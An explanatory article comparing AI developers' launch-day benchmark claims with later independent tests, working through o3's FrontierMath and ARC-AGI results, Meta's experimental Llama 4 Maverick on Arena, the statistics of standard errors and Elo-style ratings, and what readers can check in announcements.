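# Launch-day capability claims and later independent tests of frontier AI models

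## What a launch announcement reports and who tests the model afterwards

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, published its own result for o3 of about 10% (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*, 2025).

AI companies publish test scores with most of their releases. Customers use the scores to choose a product, journalists repeat them, and forecasters add them to trend lines to predict when more powerful AI will arrive. A *launch number* is a test score that a developer publishes when it announces a model. An *independent score* is a score on the same test when someone other than the developer runs it. The two sometimes match, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods,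 cites research from 2024 in which third-party evaluations often produced substantially lower scores. A gap does not prove cheating, because the developer and the tester may have used different versions of the model, questions, amounts of computing power or software. In o3's case, both the model and the set of questions had changed by April.

### What an announcement contains

Most announcements centre on a table or chart of scores. OpenAI's live video presenting o3 showed two bar charts side by side within a few minutes, according to a log kept by the programmer Simon Willison. One gave scores on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, with 83.3% for OpenAI's earlier model o1 and 96.7% for o3. The other gave scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 78.0% for o1 and 87.7% for o3. The charts included only OpenAI models, so they showed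 the company's own progress but did not compare o3 with competitors' models.

The *headline result* is the number that a launch announcement leads with, and developers usually choose it because it is surprising. OpenAI had such a result on FrontierMath, a test on which Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored less than 2%.

Many announcements also demonstrate the model carrying out a task, live or on video. The developer picks the task and, for a recording, which attempt to show. Viewers learn that the model can do the task but not how often it fails.

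Large developers also publish a *system card*, a longer document on how the model behaves and which risks the developer looked for. It usually gives more detail on method than the announcement does. OpenAI's card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, for example, covers how reliably the models refuse requests for forbidden content, on a standard and a harder set of prompts, and whether they wrongly refuse harmless requests. An automatic grader marked the answers, and both models scored about the same as o1. These scores are still launch numbers, because OpenAI wrote the prompts and ran the tests.

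### The terms behind a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. FrontierMath originally had 350 problems from expert mathematicians, with the 50 hardest in a separate part named Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so both of o3's scores come from an older version of the test.

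The *version* of a model matters because one product name can cover several models. The *released model* is the version customers can use. In December 2024, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a puzzle benchmark, tested a model labeled o3-preview. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model.

*Test-time compute* is the computing a model uses to answer, as opposed to the computing used to train it. Testers often count it in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Many models have a *reasoning effort* setting, such as low, medium or high, that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave models between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens per problem and repeated chances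 to submit an answer. Scores on FrontierMath and several other benchmarks kept rising well past the usual limits. The team therefore recommends that evaluators publish a curve of scores against computing instead of a single figure.

The *harness* is the test software that sets a model's tools and memory and collects its answers. Epoch AI's harness for FrontierMath lets the model run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time, forces it to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and ends the attempt at one million. Small details like these can determine a score. On GPQA Diamond, where random guessing yields 25%, Epoch AI measured 15% for two older models and 13% for a third because they did not write their answers in the format the harness required.

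*Contamination* means that a model's training data includes test questions or answers. A contaminated model may recall answers it could not have worked out. One safeguard is a *held-out set* of questions, which the tester keeps from the developer so that a leak or special training can be detected. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the held-out ones, the reverse of what training on the answers would have produced.

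### How much of a score is chance

Even with the model, the harness and the computing fixed, a score would move if the test contained different questions of the same kind. The *standard error* is the typical size of that movement. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula counts each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. Each of these marks has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and taking the square root puts the result on the same scale as the score.

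Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% on 290 FrontierMath problems, so its standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90/290) = 0.018, or about 2 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4, which has only 48 problems, so its standard error is larger, at about 6 points. Epoch AI publishes these margins beside the scores. A model's score on an endless supply of similar questions would usually fall within two standard errors of its measured score, so 19% on Tier 4 is compatible with anything from roughly 8% to 30%.

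Results also vary when the questions stay the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in the ChatGPT web app and one in the usual harness. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four were the same.

The standard error printed beside a score covers only chance variation. A change of harness or model version can shift the score much further. The two scores for o3, each from well over a hundred problems, differ by fifteen points. This is several standard errors, so something other than chance must explain the difference.

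### Three quantities that a reader may want to know

A number in a launch announcement may relate to any of three things. The *best attainable result* is what the developer can get from the model at any cost, with custom software and as much computing power as it wants. *Ordinary performance* is how well the released model does at the settings customers normally use and the prices they normally pay. *Usefulness* is how much the model helps with real work.

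A claim can be accurate about the best result a model can attain but wrong about its ordinary performance. ARC Prize, an outside tester, found that o3-preview scored 76% in its low-compute setting and 88% once the foundation lifted its limits on computing, but neither score is for the o3 that customers later received. OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath and Epoch AI's 10% may likewise both be accurate, since OpenAI reported what it achieved in December and Epoch AI tested the released model in a standard harness.

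Even when an outsider runs the test, the score may show the best a system can do rather than how it ordinarily performs. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system for research mathematics that solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI entered the problems and retrieved the answers itself, and the developers could not see the problems or watch the system at work. But the system ran outside Epoch AI's usual harness, which sets a hard limit on tokens, so its 48% score is not directly comparable with those of models run under that limit.

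Which quantity matters depends on the reader's purpose. Someone worried about misuse may need both ends of the range. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results with a lot of computing indicate what well-funded groups could do, while results with little computing indicate what everyone else could do. It can be hard to tell which quantity a given number describes. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online post, contrasts OpenAI's reported 32% on FrontierMath with the writer's own experience of models seeming to go in circles on ninth-grade competition problems. The writer grants that OpenAI's methods for drawing out performance might have helped on those problems too, but doubts they would have made a big difference.

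A benchmark score is an even weaker measure of usefulness, because much paid work lacks the complete problem statement and checkable answer that a benchmark problem has.

### The outside testers

Five organisations produce most of the independent scores that appear in discussions of new models.

Epoch AI runs a selection of benchmarks on leading models, usually several times, with the same documented settings for each model, and publishes logs of many of the runs. Most of its funding for this work comes from philanthropic grants and donations, and some comes from commissioned projects. Its results can differ from a developer's even for a released model with no unusual computing involved. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences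 in settings but could not identify which ones, because people who run benchmarks often do not publish their prompts.

The nonprofit ARC Prize maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks. The puzzles in these benchmarks require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples, and most people find them fairly easy. The foundation keeps some puzzles off the public web and uses them for its official scores.

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a request, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating, the *Arena score*, which measures which answers people prefer and only indirectly whether those answers are correct.

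Artificial Analysis is a company that runs the same set of tests on models from many developers and combines the results in an index. It also measures speed and price, which makes it a convenient source on ordinary performance.

METR is a research nonprofit best known for measuring a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes about half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to do it. Epoch AI's *o3* lists a time horizon of 2 hours for o3 and 17 hours 25 minutes for the best model on record.

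Independent results usually arrive weeks to months after a model's release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), which compiles scores for 34 models from ten developers. Amin remarks on this delay but does not measure it, and also notes that developers supply most scores for the newest models. Some independent tests come much faster. OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, Epoch AI published its FrontierMath result two days later, and ARC Prize had results within about a week. But OpenAI had announced a 25% score on FrontierMath on December 20, 2024, so outsiders had to wait almost four months for a released model on which to check it.

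Independent scores from a model's first days have their own weaknesses, and a low one may reflect an overloaded connection. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts interrupted 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI was short of time and sent those problems straight to marking, where they generally scored zero. Grok 4 scored 2% on the test. Technical failures also led Epoch AI to test GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website.

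### How common outside testing is

Outsiders test famous models within days of release, but most models are not famous. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, November 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The reports were drawn at random from 64 linked in the documentation of a widely used software library. Eight of the 40 include a third-party evaluation. In 22, the developers took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, and in eight they reran all the models under one setup.

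Developers sometimes have to copy a competitor's reported scores because they cannot run its model themselves. Two neighbouring figures in a score table may therefore come from different test harnesses, and the reader cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the models. The French company Mistral avoided this problem in its report on Mistral 7B by rerunning every comparison model with its own testing software.

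Two language models coded the reports behind these counts, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that each quotation existed, but no human has checked the coding. The two coders agreed well on the items relevant here, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.73 to 0.88. The study leaves out closed models such as OpenAI's and 80 model designs whose documentation links to no paper. It counts only the outside evaluations that appear in a developer's own report, so it cannot show how many of the other 32 models had outside tests later.

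### Which tests developers highlight

Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark named in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers during 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks. AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the analysed announcements, and GPQA Diamond and the programming test LiveCodeBench were the next most popular overall. However, 63.2% of the benchmarks were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Some of this variation is to be expected, because the dataset includes models that generate images, audio and video, which need their own tests.

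Developers also commonly report their models' results on benchmarks they wholly or partly created. There are 36 such benchmarks, just over half of which date from 2025. Developers disagree on what a test measures. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding test, while others classed it as a test of reasoning or, in one case, "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Developers kept citing benchmarks with known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the dataset came after that report. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety or bias, which developers usually cover in system cards that the dataset does not include.

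Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now serve more as marketing than as measurement. Their data are better evidence of which tests developers choose than of why they choose them. A developer may report a rare test because it makes the model look good, or because the model does something that older tests don't measure. In either case, if no other developer reports the test, readers can't compare the launch score with other models' scores until an outside tester runs several models on the same questions.

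## Finding out which version of the model was tested

A launch score and an independent score may belong to different versions of a model, as with o3. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is an even clearer case, because the high-scoring version and the downloadable version both ended up on the same public leaderboard.

### A score of 1417 for an experimental version

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), presented the Maverick model as better than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. The post also reported a score of 1417 on Arena, the website that ranks models by people's votes. That put Maverick in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta attributed this score to "an experimental chat version". A few lines later, it invited readers to download Maverick without mentioning that the download was a different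 model.

Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter article from the time, reports that many users soon remarked that the model behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere, even with the standing instructions Meta recommended. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers then established that the Arena version, which Meta had optimized for conversation, was not the one it had released.

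Arena responded on April 8 with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. It published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head contests, with the answers and votes. It said Meta should have made clear that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customized to appeal to human voters. It also promised to update its policies and to add the version Meta had posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

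The released model's full name is Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. By April 11 it ranked 32nd on the leaderboard, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported. Most of those rivals had been available for some time. The released model scored about 1273, which was 144 points below the launch score.

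The fall of thirty places makes the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) confirmed the rank but pointed out that many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score, so a small difference in points could mean a large difference in rank. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used model, ranked below some older and less popular ones. The released Maverick did fairly well on tests with fixed answers. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th on an index that combines many benchmarks, out of the 101 models the institute tracked at the time. Epoch AI's own run of GPQA Diamond roughly reproduced Meta's launch number.

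### What Meta denied and what LeCun said

Some critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied this outright. The Decoder reported that he attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly. His denial did not address Meta's use of a separate version on Arena, which the company had acknowledged.

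In January 2026 the *Financial Times* published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, who said that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This goes further than the Arena episode because it suggests that other launch numbers, which LeCun did not identify, may also have come from versions that customers never received.

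LeCun was a senior insider, and his account fits what was already public. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had recently said he had had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company built on a rival approach. His statement is good evidence that people inside Meta regarded the launch numbers as misleading, but weaker evidence about any particular number other than the 1417.

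### How votes become an Arena score

Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank chess players and sports teams. The method gives each AI model a single strength score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Ranking by share of wins would be simpler, but a model could then climb by meeting weak opponents.

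Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the calculation, which is a logistic regression. A computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes as probable as possible. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will end up above C even if the two have never met. Arena then stretches the strengths onto the scale familiar from chess ratings. On that scale, ignoring ties, a model with score R₁ beats a model with score R₂ with probability

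1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

The two Mavericks differ by 1417 − 1273 = 144 points, which gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−144/400)) = 0.70. In a direct comparison, we would expect voters to prefer the experimental version about 70% of the time. A 10-point gap corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%, which no user would notice, and a 400-point gap corresponds to 91%.

This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 1417 means little without the scores of other models from the same leaderboard on the same date. A 70% win rate also does not mean that the experimental version was right more often, since voters may like an answer for its tone or layout and often have no way of checking it.

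### Why style control moved the experimental version from second to fifth

In the contests that Arena published, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis, which voters seem to have liked. Arena already had a method, called *style control*, for estimating how much such features contribute to a score.

Style control adds terms to the regression for how the two answers in each contest differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates the effect of these differences on the vote at the same time as the strengths of the models. If voters across the site tend to choose longer answers, length receives a positive weight. Some of the wins of a model that always writes long answers are then attributed to length, and the model's score falls.

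The length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 2% for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020), but 33% for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60). Li and colleagues found that length mattered most and that formatting had a much smaller effect.

With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, and its score fell from 1417 to 1307. Style control changes the other models' scores too, so the ranks are easier to interpret than the scores. Arena later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the experimental Maverick dropped again once the regression accounted for tone and emojis.

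Style control can correct too much or too little. A longer answer may win because it includes an explanation the user needed, but the regression treats that added length the same as padding. It also cannot correct for features that nobody has measured. Even after controlling for length and formatting, the experimental version ranked fifth, while the released model ranked 32nd on the ordinary list. The ranks come from different lists, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Meta had changed more than the length and formatting of the answers.

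### How much can come from picking the best of many versions

Meta had tested many versions on Arena before the launch. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data on about 2 million contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and identified 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in March 2025, plus 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 such versions on the main leaderboard between January and March. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena, and they disclose this in the paper.

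Arena allowed developers to test unreleased versions under anonymous labels, see the scores privately and publish only the version they preferred. This creates a *selection effect*, meaning that the published score tends to be higher because the developer picked it as the best of several. Some of the increase may be luck, since every measured score includes some luck and the version with the highest score is likely to have had good luck. That part tends to shrink when new people vote. Voters may also truly prefer the winning version. That difference lasts, but it benefits customers only if the company releases that version.

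The size of the luck can be calculated. Suppose that all 27 versions were equally good and that each score had a 95% interval of plus or minus 11 points. Such an interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the standard error is 11/1.96, or 5.6 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.0 standard errors above the centre. The best-looking version would therefore score about 11 points above its true strength. The number of versions matters less than one might expect:

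| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the highest score, in standard errors | Excess in points, if the interval is ±11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 |

The number of votes matters more. If a model meets opponents of similar strength whose scores are well established, the standard error of its score is about 347/√n points after n votes, so an interval of plus or minus 11 points requires roughly 3,800 votes. With only 1,000 votes per version, the standard error would be 11 points, and the best of 27 versions would gain about 22 points by luck. Luck alone would produce a gain of 144 points only if each version had a standard error of 72 points, which corresponds to about 23 votes, far fewer than Arena collects before it lists a model.

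Singh and colleagues also tested this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the difference is ordinary noise because the intervals around the two scores, each about 20 points either way, overlap. That is true. With standard errors of about 11 points, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable. But the objection does not answer the paper's point that a developer who may choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

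A second test used two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had performed about equally on Cohere's own measures. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. This is closer to what a developer does before a launch, when it must choose among several good candidates.

The sharpest dispute was over how large the effect can get. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures come from simulations, whose results depend heavily on how much the versions are assumed to differ. Arena replied that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the amount of variation between versions in their original plot. It estimated the gain from selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It argued that any larger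 gain must come from a model that people actually prefer, and that helping developers find that model is part of the site's purpose.

Arena's figure is close to the 13 points in the table for 50 versions, so its argument about the size of the luck is more convincing. The evidence on fairness is more mixed. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories and described the testing policy as unstated. Arena answered that it had published the policy in March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. A published policy can still favour companies with many versions to submit. Each private version also gives its developer more of the requests that Arena's users type, which are useful for training.

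Luck of this kind accounts for perhaps a tenth of Maverick's 144 points. The rest reflects a real difference in what voters liked. On a podcast about a month after the launch, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top of Arena, and that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

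An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows how such tuning might work. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other kinds of task. Arena noted that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and that a language model judges the answers, so the gain among human voters could differ. The paper does not show that Meta trained the experimental Maverick this way. The researchers also had no access to the scores of the 27 private versions, so they could not tell how Meta chose among them or whether the experimental Maverick was one of them.

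### Arena's rules in 2026

LMArena's mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* does not rule out a repeat. It restricts the leaderboard to publicly available models but does not require developers to confirm that the version tested is the one they will release.

For models that appear on the leaderboard before their general release, the April 30, 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires the developer to state in writing that the tested and public versions are identical, and to release the model within two weeks of the score. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version. The developer must also keep the model accessible to Arena for at least 30 days. A more recent version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these conditions, requires the public release to be global, and drops a sentence that let developers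 choose the standing instructions for a public model during testing.

Arena has dealt with luck separately. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 the site began to mark a score as "preliminary" if the votes came from anonymous testing before the release. The mark stays until enough people have voted on the released model. The new votes reduce the effect of early luck, so if a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will on average halve the excess.

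Developers may still test several private versions without publishing the results. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three versions at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal. It will not, however, stop a test of a public model once it has begun, so a developer cannot withdraw a released model because the early votes are unfavorable.

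Arena has also changed how it calculates scores. By August 2025 style control was the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of contest, held in the middle of an ordinary conversation. It corrected these votes for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left and to favour models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Scores from 2026 are therefore not comparable with Maverick's 1417. Arena now also shows a range of possible ranks for each model, which makes it easier to see when a difference of several places may be due to chance.

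### What to look for in an announcement

The best place to start is the exact name of the tested model. The names of the two Mavericks both include "Llama-4-Maverick" and differ only in the rest. It helps to check for words such as "experimental", "preview" or "chat", and for dates and reasoning settings. In December 2025 Arena renamed "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat", a day after it had added a separate reasoning version of the same model. Anyone who had quoted the score under the old name could easily have attributed it to the wrong version. Arena also still adds experimental versions to its leaderboard, such as "amazon-nova-experimental-chat-26-02-10" in March 2026.

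Footnotes and captions often contain qualifications that the headline leaves out. Meta disclosed that its Arena score came from an experimental version, but many readers missed this because the phrase appeared in a sentence about the value for money of Maverick as a whole. A reader who finds such a phrase can look for a score for the ordinary version. If the announcement gives none, the ordinary version's result is unknown, and the experimental score is at best a rough upper limit.

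It also helps to check whether outsiders can get the tested version, either as a download or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The name on the download page or price list should match the name beside the score. If outsiders can't run that version, they can't check the score, which is the best result the company could attain rather than what customers will get. A promise to release the version later is worth following up, since the company may change the model before then.

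The last thing to establish is whether one version of the model produced every score in the table. A company could use a talkative version for Arena and a more careful one for science questions, and every number would be accurate even though no single version could achieve them all. Few companies say explicitly in their announcements that all the scores come from the same version. Outside tests of the released model can help readers check this if they cover several rows of the table. Such tests reproduced Maverick's GPQA Diamond score but not its Arena score, so a reader who had checked only one would have got the wrong impression of the other.

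## Finding out which questions and how much computing produced the score

A score depends on the questions in the test and how much computing the developer allowed for each answer, as well as on the model. OpenAI's launch score for o3 on FrontierMath was more than double Epoch AI's later result. Enough details are public to test the possible explanations one at a time.

### What FrontierMath asks and how it gives marks

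Each FrontierMath problem has one definite answer, often a whole number or a formula. The model submits a short Python program that returns its answer. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) explains that a correct final answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. A nearly complete solution therefore earns nothing, and a correct answer earns the full point even if the reasoning behind it is poor. Epoch AI asked for problems whose answers are hard to guess, but one contributor, commenting on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, thought the problems varied greatly in this respect.

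The problems also vary in difficulty. *o3*, a forum post from December 2024, describes the three tiers that existed at the time. About a quarter of the problems resemble undergraduate exercises or problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Half are at the level of graduate exams, and the last quarter are early research problems. In principle, a model could score 25% without solving any research problems.

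### Two bars on OpenAI's chart

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, presented the FrontierMath result in the launch video of December 20, 2024. Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a machine-made transcript, records Chen saying that all other models scored below 2% and that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test time settings". The quoted phrase means that OpenAI let o3 use an unusually large amount of computing on each problem, but Chen did not say how much.

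The chart in the video showed a second, lower score for o3. The post *o3* put the darker part of the bar at about 7% and noted that OpenAI had not explained the lighter part, which reached 25%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, later confirmed the general pattern in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, saying that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each included two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%.

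Epoch AI's result of about 10% for the released o3 is therefore close to OpenAI's lower figure. The dispute is about what OpenAI did differently to get its higher figure.

### Why chance and the choice of questions cannot explain the gap

Epoch AI suggested that its results might differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, used more test-time compute, or ran different questions. OpenAI ran 180 problems from a version of the test dated November 26, 2024, and Epoch AI ran 290 from a version dated February 28, 2025. *o3 oh my* quotes a thread about the launch that also attributes the 25% to the November version.

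Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. The standard error of a 25% score on 180 problems is √(0.25 × 0.75/180), or 3.2 percentage points. For 10% on 290 problems it is 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(3.2² + 1.8²) = 3.7 points

The 15-point gap is about four times this. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

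The released o3 solved 10% of Epoch AI's 290 problems, or 29. If those 290 include all 180 of the older problems that OpenAI used, o3 would have scored at most 16% (29/180) on OpenAI's questions. Reaching 16% would require o3 to have failed all 110 newer problems, which is unrealistic. If it did equally well on old and new problems, it solved about 18 of the 180, which is again 10%.

The calculation assumes that the newer set contains all of the older one. Epoch AI has not published a list that would prove this, but its descriptions of the sets give some support. It calls OpenAI's 180 problems a subset of FrontierMath, and it described its own set as the full one when it compared its o3-mini result with OpenAI's. However, the 290 problems leave out ten that Epoch AI made public, and some or all of those ten may have been among the 180. If all ten were, and o3 solved them, its maximum would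 rise to 39/180, or 22%. A score above 25% requires at least 46 solved problems, so at least seven more would have to come from problems that Epoch AI dropped or rewrote between November and February. That is possible, but it requires more than one unlikely assumption to be true.

The question set may still have contributed a few points. A reader can calculate the same kind of limit for any benchmark where the tester's set contains the developer's, by dividing the number of problems the model solved in the tester's run by the number in the developer's set. If the launch score is well above that limit, something besides the choice of questions must have changed.

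### What o3-mini adds

The gap was even wider for o3-mini, which OpenAI released on January 31, 2025. In its launch post, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini at high reasoning effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool. Epoch AI measured 11% for the same model and effort setting.

OpenAI also reported a score of over 28% on the hardest of the three tiers. This is more than twice what Epoch AI measured across all the tiers, so an easier mix of problems in the older set cannot explain the difference. Access to Python is not a good explanation either, since Epoch AI's harness also provides it. OpenAI called the figures provisional. The chart in the post showed results without tools, so the text and the chart gave different scores for the same model on the same test.

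Glazer had seen the reasoning that o3-mini wrote during the high-scoring run, and described it as extremely long. In it, the model disputed its earlier steps, corrected many of its mistakes and backtracked until it reached a solution it expressed confidence in. This is good evidence that extra computing accounted for much of the score, although Glazer could not rule out contributions from the harness or from voting among several answers. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get that level of performance from the model.

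For o3, the two bars on OpenAI's chart support the same conclusion. The model that scored about 7% in December was presumably the same one that scored 25%, so settings alone could explain a difference of that size, without a change of version. Those settings include both computing and the harness, and OpenAI has not published the details needed to separate their effects.

Epoch AI's token limit was also fairly tight by later standards. In November 2025 the institute raised it tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. The limit is now one million tokens per problem, which implies that o3 had about 100,000 in April 2025. A higher limit might have raised o3's score somewhat. Epoch AI's scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable, so it reran a selection of recent models.

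### The retest of o3 on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1, the older of ARC Prize's puzzle benchmarks, provides a cleaner comparison because the same outside organisation tested o3 before and after its release, on the same 100 puzzles it keeps off the public web. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the December test, which used low and high compute settings. After OpenAI released a different model as o3, ARC Prize renamed the December system "o3-preview" and tested the new one.

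| Model and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3-preview, high compute | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | – |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | – |
| Released o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |

The scores for low and medium effort come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles in that first test and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this figure off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct, so the 37 were probably the easier puzzles. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* later reported a score of 60.8%, confirming that 82% was far too high.

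The figures in the December report show that the extra computing went into making more attempts at each puzzle, not into thinking longer about each attempt. The low-compute setting made six attempts at each puzzle and used 33.5 million tokens in total, or about 56,000 per attempt. The high-compute setting made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, about 170 times as many, and used 5.7 billion tokens, which is also about 56,000 per attempt. The system then had to settle on an answer.

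ARC Prize describes voting as a common way to do this. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a puzzle in 30% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer in more than 5%. In 1,024 attempts, the right answer would receive about 307 votes and the most common wrong answer at most about 51, so voting would almost always select the right one. Voting does not help if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

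Even at low compute, o3-preview used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, more than three times what the released o3 probably had for each FrontierMath problem under Epoch AI's limit. At high compute, it used 57 million per puzzle.

The costs are less certain than the scores because OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize estimated them from the prices of other models. It listed the low-compute run at $200 per puzzle in mid-2025, then lowered this to $26 in December 2025, when it switched to the price of o3-pro, a more expensive version of o3. For comparison, ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle. By either estimate, o3-preview's scores cost far more per puzzle than the released model's 50 cents.

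Computing does not explain the whole drop from December to April. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. It had also tuned the released model for chat and other products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that, according to OpenAI, the released o3 is a smaller model. More computing did not reliably help the released version, since o3-pro scored 59.3% at $4.16 per puzzle and o3 scored about the same at an eighth of the cost.

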